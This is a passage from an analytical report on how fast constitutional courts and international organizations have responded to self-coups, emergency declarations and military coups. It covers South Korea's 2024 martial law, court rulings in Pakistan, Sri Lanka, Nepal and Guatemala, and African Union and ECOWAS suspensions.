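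Bjørnskov and Voigt estimate that disaster deaths were about 16% higher where the constitution gave the executive one standard deviation more power. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power instead of concentrating on relief.

The link between emergency powers and deaths was not significantly stronger when a government had declared an emergency, although the researchers could not estimate this precisely. If leaders were misusing these powers, the harm should mostly appear once they had declared an emergency. Countries with permissive constitutions may instead be worse governed in ways the study did not measure. Bjørnskov and Voigt also report that human rights suffer more where emergencies are easy to declare, but in their main results the interaction between the size of a disaster and the ease of declaring an emergency is not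 statistically significant for either of two human rights indexes.

Governments sometimes ignore the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations, or 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely to break the rules. So were governments that needed a second chamber's approval, perhaps because they had one more rule to break. The requirement may still prevent some declarations, since the study cannot count emergencies that leaders never declared for fear of losing the vote.

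*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely under permissive emergency rules, so looser rules did not keep governments within the law.

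## How long constitutional courts take to rule

In most countries, a court makes the final decision on whether an emergency decree or an order closing parliament is lawful. Courts rarely act as fast as South Korea's parliament did in 2024, but a few have been nearly as fast. Times in the table are in days from the executive act (day 0).

| Case | Executive act | First interim limit | Final ruling | Effect |
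|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1993 | President dissolves Congress and dismisses the top courts, May 25 | None | Day 0 | President leaves on day 7 |
| Pakistan, 2022 | President dissolves parliament for the prime minister, April 3 | None | Day 4 | Parliament meets on day 6 |
| United Kingdom, 2019 | Government obtains an order suspending parliament, August 28 | None | Day 27 | Parliament meets on day 28 |
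| Sri Lanka, 2018 | President dissolves parliament, November 9 | Day 4 | Day 34 | Parliament meets from day 5 |
| Nepal, 2021 | President dissolves parliament again, May 22 | None | Day 51 | New prime minister takes office on day 52 |
| United States, 1952 | President seizes steel mills, April 8 | Day 21, lifted a day later | Day 55 | Government returns the mills at once |
| Nepal, 2020–21 | President dissolves parliament, December 20 | None | Day 65 | Parliament meets on day 77 |
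| South Korea, 2024–25 | President declares martial law, December 3 | Day 11 | Day 122 | President loses office at once |

All of these courts ruled against the executive, so the table can't show how often courts do so. Courts sometimes side with the executive, as the Philippine Supreme Court did when it upheld martial law in 2017.

Even the successful rulings were mostly slow compared with a rapid self-coup. Only the courts in Guatemala and Pakistan ruled by day 4, which is when Fujimori removed Peru's top judges in his self-coup. Four of the eight final rulings took longer than the Reichstag's 45-day deadline in 1933.

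### Rulings on closed parliaments

When a leader closes parliament, the court usually has a known deadline, either the next election or the date parliament is due back.

On April 3, 2022, Pakistan's National Assembly was about to vote on removing Prime Minister Imran Khan when the deputy speaker threw out the motion, saying it was part of a foreign plot and breached the constitutional duty of loyalty to the state. Khan then had the president dissolve the assembly. The Supreme Court opened a case the same day without waiting for a petition. Khan's side argued that courts could not inquire into parliamentary proceedings, but four days later, on April 7, five judges unanimously restored the assembly and ordered it to meet on April 9. The speaker stalled all day on April 9 and resigned shortly before midnight, after the Supreme Court had opened its building that night. Khan lost the vote soon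 afterwards.

President Maithripala Sirisena of Sri Lanka dissolved parliament on November 9, 2018, two weeks after dismissing the prime minister, Ranil Wickremesinghe. Petitioners challenged the dissolution in the Supreme Court on November 12, and the court suspended it the next day. Parliament met on November 14 and voted against Sirisena's new prime minister, Mahinda Rajapaksa. Sirisena relied on a clause that gave the president a general power to dissolve parliament. In December seven judges held unanimously that he could not use it in the first four and a half years of a term unless two-thirds of parliament asked him to. Even without the interim order, the final ruling would have come before the election, which was set for January 5, but parliament would have lost a month in which it was challenging Rajapaksa.

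In 2019 Prime Minister Boris Johnson obtained an order to prorogue Britain's parliament, or end its session, for five weeks before the planned departure from the European Union. The government argued that prorogation was a political matter on which judges had no legal standard to apply. The English High Court agreed, but Scotland's senior judges did not. On September 24 all 11 Supreme Court justices held the order unlawful because it stopped parliament from doing its work without a reasonable justification. They treated the order as if it had never existed, so the ruling required no action from the government, and the speaker reopened the House of Commons the next morning. The Supreme Court had issued no interim order, and parliament had lost two weeks by the time it ruled.

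Nepal's Supreme Court twice restored a parliament that President Bidya Devi Bhandari had dissolved on the advice of Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli, both times before the planned election. Oli claimed that any prime minister in a parliamentary system could seek a new mandate, but the judges held in February 2021 that the constitution allowed a dissolution only if parliament could not form a government. Despite that ruling, Bhandari and Oli dissolved parliament again three months later. The judges restored it and ordered Bhandari to appoint the opposition leader, Sher Bahadur Deuba, as prime minister.

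### South Korea's 111 days

The South Korean Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol on April 4, 2025, 122 days after he declared martial law and 111 days after the National Assembly impeached him. In 2004, the court took 63 days to decide the impeachment of President Roh Moo-hyun, whom it kept in office. In 2017, it removed President Park Geun-hye after 91 days.

According to the dates in Kim's *Yoon Suk Yeol's Impeachment Trial*, the court held its first formal hearing 31 days after the impeachment. The 11 hearings took 42 days, ending on February 25. The court then deliberated for 38 days, compared with only 11 in Park's case.

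The judges held the hearings quickly. The first lasted four minutes because Yoon did not appear, but the law let them proceed without him at the second. They set a series of hearing dates even though his lawyers objected that they needed more time to prepare. After the hearings ended, the court took weeks to rule and never explained the delay. During those weeks it also ruled on the impeachment of Prime Minister Han Duck-soo.

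The delay did less harm than its length suggests because impeachment automatically suspends a South Korean president. Yoon lost his powers at 7:24 p.m. on December 14 (day 11), according to The Korea Times. Without the automatic suspension, he would have commanded the armed forces throughout the trial.

Yoon's suspension gave his powers to Han. The Constitutional Court had only six of its nine justices when the case arrived, and removing a president takes six votes however many seats are filled, so a single justice could have kept Yoon in office. On December 26 the Assembly chose three more justices, but Han refused to appoint them, which could have stopped the trial. The Assembly impeached Han the next day, and his replacement, Choi Sang-mok, appointed two of the three on December 31. With eight justices, keeping Yoon in office would have taken three votes. The court voted unanimously to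 remove him, as Lee (2026) notes in a chronology for the news agency Newsis.

Han's motive is still in dispute. He argued that no clear rule let an acting president appoint justices. In March 2025, five of the eight justices found that his refusal to appoint them had broken the law, but only one of the five thought it serious enough to remove him. The court also saw too little evidence that he had meant to disable it. On November 30, 2026, a criminal court sentenced him to three years in prison after finding that he had withheld the appointments to impede the impeachment case, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-PM Han sentenced to 3 years in prison in dereliction of duty* (2026). Choi (2026), reporting on the verdict for inews24, notes that the two courts applied different tests, one for removal from office and the other for a crime.

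### The criminal trials

The criminal courts were never going to be fast enough to affect who governed. The first of Yoon's martial law cases to reach the Supreme Court ended on July 9, 2026, 583 days after the declaration, as Kim (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. This is how the main cases stood in early December 2026:

| Defendant and charge | Latest judgment | Status |
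|---|---|---|
| Yoon, leading an insurrection | Life in prison, February 2026 | Appeal ruling due January 26, 2027 |
| Yoon, bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | Seven years, upheld July 9, 2026 | Final |
| Yoon, sending drones into North Korea | 23 years on appeal, December 4, 2026 | Supreme Court appeal possible |
| Yoon, perjury | Acquitted on appeal, September 2026 | Supreme Court set its ruling for November 26 |
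| Han, role in the insurrection | 15 years, overturned November 19, 2026 | Back before the Seoul High Court |
| Han, failing to appoint justices | Three years, November 30, 2026 | Appeal possible |

Prosecutors are again seeking the death penalty for former President Yoon Suk Yeol in the insurrection case, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). Yoon maintains that he declared martial law only to warn an opposition-controlled parliament. The Korea Herald's *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made* (2026), by a journalist also named Yoon, gives the date of the appeal ruling, which will come 784 days after the declaration.

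The drone case could change the date the seizure began. Prosecutors say Yoon sent drones over Pyongyang from October 2024 to provoke North Korea. The appeals court found that he approved the operation to create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). But the court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23, after taking a narrower view of what counts as benefiting the enemy. The operation was secret, so no court or parliament could have responded to it at the time, and the first open act still came on December 3.

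The Supreme Court held that Han was guilty of pressing ministers to sign the decree after Yoon announced it, but not of helping to summon them beforehand, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026). Ministers deciding whether to attend such a meeting now have a rough idea of where criminal liability begins. That may help prevent another attempt, but a judgment two years after the event can do little more.

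### What slows a court down

Most courts cannot start a case themselves. Someone with standing, a legal right to sue over the act, has to bring it. In the United States, standing usually requires a concrete injury, which the steel companies could easily show because President Harry Truman had seized their mills. Only the Assembly could send Yoon's case to the Constitutional Court. A parliamentary majority can therefore protect a leader from this kind of review indefinitely.

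Hearings take longer when the court has to establish facts. South Korea's judges questioned generals, ministers and intelligence officials about who had ordered what. The British justices needed only three days of argument, because both sides accepted when Johnson had obtained the order and the dispute was about the law.

Vacancies can stop a court from hearing cases. The district court that convicted Han found that he had exploited the shortage of justices, which could have stalled the impeachment case, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's ex-PM Han sentenced to 3 years in prison* (2026). South Korean law normally requires seven justices to hear a case. The Constitutional Court had suspended that rule in another case two months before martial law, when three justices retired without being replaced. Without the suspension, the court would have been one justice short of the requirement when the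 impeachment trial began. Two more justices were due to retire on April 18, 2025, two weeks after the ruling. AI tools might shorten research and drafting, but they could not have filled the vacancies.

Disputes over which judges should hear a case can also delay a ruling. In Nepal's second case, lawyers objected to two of the judges, and the chief justice had to form a new panel.

Appeals matter most in countries where any judge can hear a constitutional challenge. Truman's lawyers argued that the president could seize the steel mills to keep weapons production going during the Korean War. A district judge rejected that argument 21 days after the seizure, but an appeals court suspended the judge's order the next day, so the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on June 2. The government would have kept them longer if the Supreme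 Court had waited for the appeals court to decide the case.

### What speeds it up

A court that can open cases on its own motion does not have to wait for a plaintiff. Judges in Guatemala and Pakistan used this power to make the two fastest rulings in the table. The power also lets judges choose which political disputes to enter, which can make them look like a party to the conflict. In 2023, Pakistan passed a law that stopped the chief justice from opening such cases alone.

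A court can issue an interim order long before it has worked out its reasons. After Han returned as South Korea's acting president, he nominated two Constitutional Court justices on April 8, 2025, and the court froze the nominations with an interim order eight days later. But judges hesitate to freeze a government's act before hearing both sides, and a higher court can quickly undo the order, as happened in the steel companies' case.

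Even a deadline written into law, which looks like the most dependable remedy for delay, can be missed or suspended. South Korea's Constitutional Court has 180 days to decide an impeachment (JURIST, *South Korea parliament approves impeachment motion against President Yoon Suk-yeol*). It ruled on Yoon's 69 days before the June 12, 2025 deadline, but the court has treated the limit as guidance, and a late ruling would still have been valid. The count also stops while vacancies leave fewer than seven justices available, so an official who keeps enough seats empty can suspend the deadline as well as weaken the court.

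### Counting from the filing

Courts usually measure their own speed from the day a case arrives. The people affected have been waiting since the act.

| Case | Days from the act | Days from filing |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, English claim | 27 | 27 |
| United Kingdom, Scottish petition | 27 | 56 |
| Sri Lanka | 34 | 31 |
| Philippines, 2017 | 42 | 29 |
| South Korea | 122 | 111 |

The Philippine court met its 30-day limit only because the limit runs from the filing of the petition, and almost a third of the 42 days before the ruling had passed by then. In Sri Lanka, counting from the prime minister's dismissal on October 26 would give 48 days, although parliament had not yet been dissolved on that date.

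The Scottish petition is unusual because a group of members of parliament filed it four weeks before the prorogation order, when there were only rumors of one. The early start helped, because Scottish judges already had the arguments when the order came, but it makes the case look like the slowest British one when days are counted from filing. An assessor should count days from the act being challenged, and find out whether the courts accept a challenge to something the government has not yet done.

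### Three disputes in the United States

Recent cases in the United States show that a government can finish acting before judges finish reviewing its actions, even where the courts are open and lawyers file within hours. None of these cases meets the definition of a self-coup, but they are useful here because the record gives unusually exact times.

On March 15, 2025, the Trump administration published a proclamation that used the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. Lawyers had filed suit early that morning. Judge James Boasberg held a hearing at 5 p.m., and two planes left for Central America during a break. At about 6:45 p.m., he told the government's lawyers that any plane carrying people covered by the case had to turn around. His written order, issued about 40 minutes later, did not repeat that instruction. The planes did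 not turn around, and El Salvador imprisoned the men.

The government argued that only the written order bound it, that the men had already left US territory when that order was issued, and that judges could not direct an operation involving foreign affairs and national security. The challengers replied that a spoken order is binding and that the government had hurried the flights to escape review. On April 7 the Supreme Court voted five to four to lift Boasberg's orders, because detainees had to bring individual habeas corpus claims where the government was holding them. All nine justices agreed that people facing removal under the act must get notice and a chance to challenge it. That protected later detainees, but the men in El Salvador stayed in prison until a prisoner exchange on July 18, 125 days after the flights.

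The Supreme Court then limited lower courts' use of their quickest tool, the universal injunction, which blocks a policy for everyone, including people who have not sued. Judges had used such rulings to block Trump's January 2025 executive order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, the first within three days. The government argued that judges had no historical authority to protect people outside the case, and that any one of hundreds of district judges could halt a national policy. The challengers said that without universal injunctions, a child's citizenship would depend on whether the parents had found a lawyer.

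In *Trump v. CASA*, on June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the government without deciding whether the citizenship order was lawful. The ruling left class actions available, and 13 days later a judge in New Hampshire used one to block the order nationwide again. Class actions have extra requirements, though, and plaintiffs with less urgent or less uniform claims would probably take longer to meet them.

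The tariff litigation took much longer. On April 2, 2025, Trump announced tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. The government argued that "regulate" covered tariffs and that judges should not second-guess the president's view of an emergency. Importers replied that the law never mentions tariffs and that tariffs are taxes, which the constitution leaves to Congress.

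A trade court ruled for the importers 56 days after Trump announced the tariffs, but an appeals court let the tariffs continue while the government appealed. The Supreme Court struck them down by six votes to three on day 324, February 20, 2026. By then the government had collected more than $100 billion from them. Trump announced a new tariff the same day under a different law, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

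The appeals court had a reason to keep the tariffs in force, since the government said that halting them would wreck trade negotiations, while importers could get their money back later. That reasoning would be much weaker for harm that a refund can't repair, such as a month in a foreign prison or a cancelled election.

### Missing, dismissed and ignored courts

Under Tunisia's 2014 constitution, the speaker or 30 members of parliament could ask the constitutional court whether an emergency still existed once 30 days had passed since the president took exceptional measures. The court had 15 days to answer. Under these rules, President Saied could have faced a ruling by early September 2021, before he issued the decree that let him make laws alone.

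Tunisia's constitutional court was supposed to exist by late 2015. Parliament had to choose four of the court's 12 members by a two-thirds majority, but the parties agreed on only one in several years of voting. In April 2021 President Kais Saied refused to sign a bill that would have lowered the threshold, arguing that the deadline for creating the court had long passed. He benefited from the court's absence three months later, but the parties had kept the seats empty for years before that.

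On the evening of May 1, 2021, the first day of El Salvador's new Legislative Assembly, President Bukele's party and its allies voted to remove all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, accusing them of obstructing the response to the pandemic. The motion received 64 of the 84 votes, more than the two-thirds the constitution requires. The judges ruled the same night that their removal was unconstitutional because the Assembly had shown no legal cause, but police escorted their replacements into the building. Four months later the new chamber held that a president could run for immediate re-election, and Bukele won a second term in 2024.

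A government that has more time can also change a court by appointing loyal judges, as Poland's did with its Constitutional Tribunal from 2015.

On the evening of September 21, 1993, President Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament by decree, although the constitution gave him no such power. The Constitutional Court met that night without a petition and ruled against him by nine votes to four. Yeltsin ignored the ruling. He argued that voters had backed him in a referendum that April and that parliament was blocking reform. After armed supporters of parliament attacked the Moscow mayor's office and the television center, the army shelled the parliament building on October 4. Three days later Yeltsin suspended the court, which did not work again until 1995.

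### Whether Guatemala's court won because it was fast

Four months before Yeltsin's decree, President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala issued a similar one. On May 25, 1993, he suspended much of the constitution, dissolved Congress and dismissed the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court, saying they were corrupt. The Constitutional Court's judges met that day anyway and declared his decree void.

The ruling had no visible effect for six days. Serrano kept governing and tried to arrange an election for a new constitutional assembly, but the electoral tribunal refused to organize it. The United States suspended aid, and business leaders worried about losing access to its market. Trade unions, Indigenous groups and the main business federation seldom agreed, but they all called for a return to the constitution.

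On May 31 the Constitutional Court ordered the ministers of defense and the interior to enforce its ruling. The army said the next day that it would comply, and Serrano left. His vice president, Gustavo Espina, then claimed the presidency. The court ruled on June 4 that Espina had disqualified himself by supporting the decree, and Congress chose the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, as president.

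Guatemala's court therefore took seven days, not a few hours, by the definition of response time used for other institutions. Its first ruling was as fast as those in Russia and El Salvador, where the president or his allies won. The outcomes differed because Guatemala's army abandoned the president, while Yeltsin's army and Bukele's police did what the executive wanted. Slower courts in Sri Lanka and Nepal prevailed because the people they ruled against still accepted that they had to obey the rulings.

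The court's speed mattered because Serrano had dismissed its judges. If the court had waited a few weeks, it would probably have had new members by the time it ruled. An early decision also gave officials a lawful reason to refuse orders while they were still deciding whether to obey. The electoral tribunal could cite it, and the generals could withdraw their support from Serrano without staging a coup of their own.

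The generals might have dropped Serrano even without the court's ruling because of the aid cuts, and one case isn't enough to separate the two effects. The three presidents who faced same-day rulings also had different levels of political support. Yeltsin had just won a referendum and Bukele was extremely popular, while Serrano had few allies left.

The court's second order is easier to copy than its first, which declared the decree void but did not require any particular person to act. The second order, issued on May 31, named two ministers who controlled the soldiers and the police, so each had to choose openly between the court and the president. An assessor should check whether a country's constitutional court can address such an order directly to commanders and ministers, and whether ignoring it would be a crime.

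## How quickly international organizations act

Foreign governments and the organizations they belong to can respond to a seizure of power by condemning it, suspending the country's membership, cutting off money or trade, or sending troops. Condemnation takes hours, and suspension usually takes days. Cutting off money can take anywhere from days to years. In 1993, the threat to Guatemala's aid and trade helped its judges resist a seizure of power. Foreign troops are seldom sent.

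An assessor should measure how long it takes for a response to change what the leader can do. A military ruler whose country loses its right to vote at a summit still commands the army and collects taxes. He has to reconsider holding on to power if he can no longer pay his soldiers, or if a neighbor's aircraft are bombing their base.

### What the rules require

| Rule | What sets it off | What can follow | Deadline for acting |
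|---|---|---|---|
| Organization of American States (OAS), Resolution 1080, 1991 | Sudden or irregular interruption of democratic government | A meeting of foreign ministers or the General Assembly | 10 days |
| OAS, Inter-American Democratic Charter, 2001 | Interruption of the democratic order, or an unconstitutional change that seriously impairs it | Diplomacy, then suspension by a two-thirds vote | None |
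| African Union | Unconstitutional change of government | Suspension, then sanctions | None |
| ECOWAS, the West African bloc | Overthrow or attempted overthrow of an elected government | Suspension, sanctions or force | None |
| European Union, Article 7 | Risk of a serious breach of EU values, then a lasting breach | A formal warning, then loss of voting rights | None |

Only the oldest of these rules, the OAS's *AG/RES. 1080 (XXI-O/91)* (1991), sets a deadline. The secretary general must immediately call together the members' ambassadors, and the ministers or the General Assembly must meet within ten days. They can then adopt any decision they think appropriate, but they don't have to adopt one.

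The OAS easily met the deadline the first time. Haiti's army deposed President Jean-Bertrand Aristide on September 30, 1991. The ambassadors called a meeting of the ministers that day at Venezuela's request, according to the United Nations. The ministers met two days later, on October 2. But Aristide didn't return to Haiti until October 15, 1994, 1,111 days after the coup, when American troops had landed with the UN Security Council's authorization.

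The Democratic Charter covers more than sudden coups. *In Defense of Democracy* (2004) points out that member states and opposition groups can also cite the charter's list of the essential elements of democracy. However, only the government can ask the OAS for help when democracy is at risk, and the OAS needs the government's consent to send a mission before a breach, so a parliament that the president has locked out can't invite one.

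The African Union's 2007 democracy charter defines unconstitutional changes to include coups, a leader's refusal to leave after losing an election, and constitutional amendments that prevent a democratic change of government. The union's 15-member Peace and Security Council decides whether to suspend a member state. Under a declaration from 2000, new rulers have up to six months to restore constitutional order before they face further sanctions.

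### African Union suspensions since 2020

The African Union has usually acted quickly after military coups. The table counts the days from each coup to the announcement of the suspension.

| Country | Coup | Days to suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 18, 2020 | 1 |
| Mali | May 24, 2021 | 8 |
| Guinea | September 5, 2021 | 5 |
| Sudan | October 25, 2021 | 2 |
| Burkina Faso | January 24, 2022 | 7 |
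| Niger | July 26, 2023 | 27 |
| Gabon | August 30, 2023 | 1 |
| Madagascar | October 14, 2025 | 1 |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 26, 2025 | 2 |

The median response time is two days, and no court ruled on South Korea's martial law that quickly. But the table leaves out Chad, which the African Union did not suspend. In April 2021, after rebels killed Chad's president, officers installed his son, Mahamat Déby, and dissolved parliament.

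A military ruler can outwait a suspension, as General Brice Oligui Nguema did in Gabon. The African Union's 2007 charter bars coup leaders from running in the election meant to restore democracy, but Oligui Nguema ran and won in April 2025. The African Union lifted Gabon's suspension that month, 609 days after his coup.

ECOWAS tried harder in Niger in 2023. On day 4 it gave the officers a week to reinstate President Mohamed Bazoum, closed borders and froze assets. On day 15 it ordered its standby force to get ready, but it did not invade. It lifted most of the sanctions on day 213, while Bazoum was still in custody. In January 2025 Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left ECOWAS, which had suspended all three and pressed them to hold elections.

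### Guinea-Bissau, 2025–26

Military officers in Guinea-Bissau seized power the day before the electoral commission was due to announce the presidential election result. Both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his challenger, Fernando Dias da Costa, had claimed victory.

| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| November 26, 2025 | 0 | Officers take power and halt the election |
| November 27 | 1 | ECOWAS suspends the country |
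| November 28 | 2 | The African Union suspends it |
| December 2 | 6 | The electoral commission says armed men destroyed most of the tally sheets |
| January 22, 2026 | 57 | The military government schedules elections for December 6 |
| August 30 | 277 | Voters approve a new constitution |

By day 6 the original count could probably no longer be completed, so any attempt to restore the result had less than a week. ECOWAS sent a delegation led by Sierra Leone's president to ask for the count to be finished, but the delegation could not recover the destroyed records.

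Guinea-Bissau's new constitution lets the president appoint and dismiss the prime minister, and dissolve parliament in a grave political crisis, according to *Guinea-Bissau approves new constitution that expands presidential powers* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The constitution also cuts parliament from 102 seats to 65 and requires presidential candidates to have lived in the country for the previous five years. Officially, 70% of voters approved it on a turnout of almost 60%. But the main opposition party boycotted the referendum, and a Reuters witness found polling stations in the capital largely empty.

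Supporters say a stronger president would end the repeated conflicts between presidents and parliaments. The head of the country's human rights league, quoted in allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau* (2026), objected that the drafters had worked in secret and removed provisions on constitutional oversight. The suspensions may have encouraged the officers to set an election date, but did not stop them from changing the president's powers before the election.

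Some people doubt that this was an ordinary coup. Nigeria's former president Goodluck Jonathan, who was there as an election observer, called it a "ceremonial coup" and asked why Embaló had been the first to announce his own overthrow. If Embaló arranged it to avoid losing the election, it was a self-coup, but no one has proved that he did. The organizations could respond within two days partly because they did not have to decide whether he had.

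### Benin, December 2025

Less than two weeks later, at about 2 a.m. on December 7, soldiers in Benin attacked the homes of senior officers. They fought the guards at the presidential palace and announced on television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. His government asked Nigeria for help. Nigerian aircraft struck the mutineers' positions and Nigerian troops crossed the border, while France provided surveillance and logistics. The coup failed that day.

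African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) calls the intervention in Benin the first military action to stop a coup under ECOWAS's 1999 security protocol. According to PRNigeria's *NAF Sustains Operations in Republic of Benin Following Failed Coup Attempt*, ECOWAS relied on Article 25(e) and ordered in troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Sierra Leone and Ivory Coast. But it announced the deployment at 7:37 p.m., more than 17 hours after the first attack and after Benin's government had said the coup had failed. Nigeria's Senate approved sending troops two days later. The intervention was fast because Nigeria's president acted before the formal approvals were complete.

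It is also unclear how much the intervention changed the outcome. Loyal guards had beaten off the attack on the palace, and Benin's government credited its own troops. But the Nigerian strikes may have prevented a longer fight, since the mutineers still held a base in the city.

Conditions in Benin were unusually favorable for outside help. Talon was free and could ask for it, much of his army was loyal, and Nigeria, the region's strongest military power, was a neighbor. In Niger, the presidential guard had held Bazoum from the first morning, and the army command sided with the coup a day later. Obasi adds in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* that Nigeria's president wanted to recover the standing he had lost over Niger and to protect cooperation against jihadist groups. A country that matters less to its neighbors would probably not get the same help.

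A response that depends on the president's invitation also cannot help when the president is seizing power. In November 2025, weeks before the coup attempt, Benin's parliament voted to lengthen presidential terms from five years to seven and create a senate with some members chosen by the president. ECOWAS did not intervene. The amendment was not a coup, and Talon was due to leave office in 2026, but the amendment's critics had no one to ask for help.

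### Peru, 1992

Resolution 1080 was tested against a self-coup when Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress on April 5, 1992. OAS ministers met on April 13 (day 8) and called for the return of democratic institutions. The United States suspended all but humanitarian aid, and international lenders held up loans. Fujimori first proposed a plebiscite on his measures. On day 43, at a meeting in the Bahamas, he promised the same ministers a new congress.

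Foreign pressure therefore changed what Fujimori did, but the ministers accepted a new congress in place of the one he had closed. The response took 231 days if measured to the election of the new congress, but it has no end date if the aim was to restore the old one, because that never happened.

OAS members agreed in December 1992 on an amendment that allows them to suspend a country whose elected government has been overthrown by force. The amendment might not have covered Peru, where Congress had lost power but the elected president was still in office.

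### Tunisia and Hungary

The African Union did not suspend Tunisia after President Kais Saied shut down parliament in July 2021. It suspended Sudan that October, two days after Sudan's generals arrested the prime minister.

A Tunisian lawyer, Ibrahim Belguith, challenged Saied's decrees at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which the African Union set up. The court ruled on September 22, 2022, that Tunisia had violated citizens' rights to take part in public affairs and to have their cases heard. It ordered the government to repeal the decrees, restore constitutional democracy and establish the constitutional court it lacked within two years. The ruling came 424 days after Saied suspended parliament and 59 days after voters approved his new constitution. Tunisia did not comply by the deadline, and in March 2025 it withdrew the right of individuals to bring new cases against it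 at the court.

In July 2023, two years after President Kais Saied closed Tunisia's parliament, the European Union signed an agreement with him that offered €105 million for controlling migration and €150 million for Tunisia's budget. European governments wanted fewer migrant boats, and some argued that Tunisia's economy might collapse without the money.

The EU was slower still with Hungary. Under Article 7, four-fifths of the member governments can declare a clear risk to the EU's values. A qualified majority can suspend the country's voting rights only after the leaders of all the other member states agree that there is a serious and persistent breach of those values.

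The European Parliament started the EU's Article 7 procedure against Hungary on September 12, 2018, by 448 votes to 197. By then, Viktor Orbán had governed for more than eight years and had replaced the constitution. EU governments held their first hearing a year later and their eighth in May 2025, still without voting on whether there was a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values. *International Organizations Enablers or Impediments for Authoritarian International Law* argues that Hungary used the EU's inefficiency to its advantage. Poland's government, which had faced its own Article 7 case since 2017, had promised to veto any sanctions against Hungary.

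The EU acted faster on funding because no single government could block the decision. In December 2022 a qualified majority of member governments froze about €6.3 billion in funds for Hungary, 232 days after the European Commission began the procedure. Hungary then passed some judicial reforms. In December 2023 the Commission gave Hungary access to about €10 billion in other blocked funds, a day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to veto decisions on Ukraine. The Commission said that Hungary had met the conditions, but many members of the European Parliament thought the Commission had given in to blackmail.

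### Why incumbents are harder to punish

After an ordinary coup, other governments can refuse to recognize the people who seized power. A president who carries out a self-coup was already the country's recognized representative, so he keeps his seat in international organizations, his allies and sometimes a veto. In 2015, ECOWAS leaders considered limiting all presidents in the region to two terms, but dropped the idea after objections from Togo and The Gambia, whose presidents had already served more than two terms.

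A breach by an elected leader is also easier to dispute than a military coup. Saied cited an emergency article of the constitution, and Orbán's laws passed with a two-thirds majority. Governments that are reluctant to act can say the matter is for the country's own courts, even if the leader has just weakened them. Some aid rules also leave out these cases. US law restricts aid when a military coup deposes an elected head of government, which closing a parliament does not do.

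*Credible Commitments?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) argues that member states protect geopolitically important countries from suspension, especially those with a lot of oil. This might explain some differences between countries, but not why Tunisia, which has little oil, escaped suspension.

The Gambia is the best counterexample to the claim that international organizations act slowly. President Yahya Jammeh accepted his election defeat in December 2016, then rejected it a week later. He left the country 43 days after that, when troops from the West African bloc ECOWAS had already entered it. However, his term had a fixed end date, and the election winner, Adama Barrow, had taken the oath of office in Senegal and could ask for help as president. No one in Tunisia or Hungary had a comparable claim to office.

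### What suspensions change

The most detailed statistics come from *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, a draft study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024). They searched news reports and other records on 534 organizations and found 104 suspensions between 1939 and 2022, more than half of them for damage to democracy. The main difficulty in measuring how suspension affects investors is that a coup frightens them whether or not the country is suspended. The study therefore compares each country with itself over time and controls for coups, election abuses, worsening human rights and wars.

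From 1984 to 2017, a country's suspension from an international organization was associated with a fall of 2.7 points on a 100-point index of political risk, where lower scores mean more danger for investors. This effect was modest, at 18% of a standard deviation, and appeared mainly in poorer countries and in those between democracy and autocracy. Suspended countries were also more likely to face later sanctions from the UN and others. For example, after Guinea-Bissau's previous coup, in April 2012, three organizations suspended the country that month and the UN imposed sanctions in May.

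But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that suspension had no significant effect on a country's level of democracy or on how soon it held its next election. These results are less reliable than those on risk, because they compare countries with each other. Organizations may suspend the worst offenders, which would hide a small benefit. The researchers also had no consistent data on smaller concessions, such as a transitional government or a promised timetable.

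The effect of money seems to depend on who receives it. In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) found that most successful coups before 1990 put a leader in power who lasted, while most later ones led to competitive elections. After the Cold War, the countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold such elections. They conclude that coup leaders who needed aid had to give donors what they wanted.

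Goldsmith found the opposite pattern after self-coups, where more economic aid tended to lower the chance of competitive elections. The analysis is only illustrative, and donors may give more to friendly leaders they do not intend to pressure. The difference is still plausible, because a new military ruler has to earn recognition, whereas an incumbent can use aid to pay the officials and supporters who keep him in power.

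### Restoration and deterrence

Sanctions and suspensions rarely bring back the government that lost power. Haiti's president Aristide and Sierra Leone's president Kabbah returned to office after foreign troops intervened. The OAS suspended Honduras six days after the 2009 coup, but the ousted president, Zelaya, never returned to office, and the interim rulers stayed until a newly elected president took over the following January. Greece's military government withdrew from the Council of Europe in December 1969, almost 32 months after its coup, just before the other members could vote to suspend it.

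Defenders of sanctions reply that their main purpose is to discourage the next coup. An officer who expects to lose aid and recognition may never attempt one, and a count of restored governments doesn't include coups that were deterred. Goemans and Marinov think this deterrence helps explain why coups became much rarer after 1991. But the nine coups in the table came after the African Union had made suspension routine. Some officers may have gone ahead because they had seen others keep power, or win an election and have the suspension lifted.

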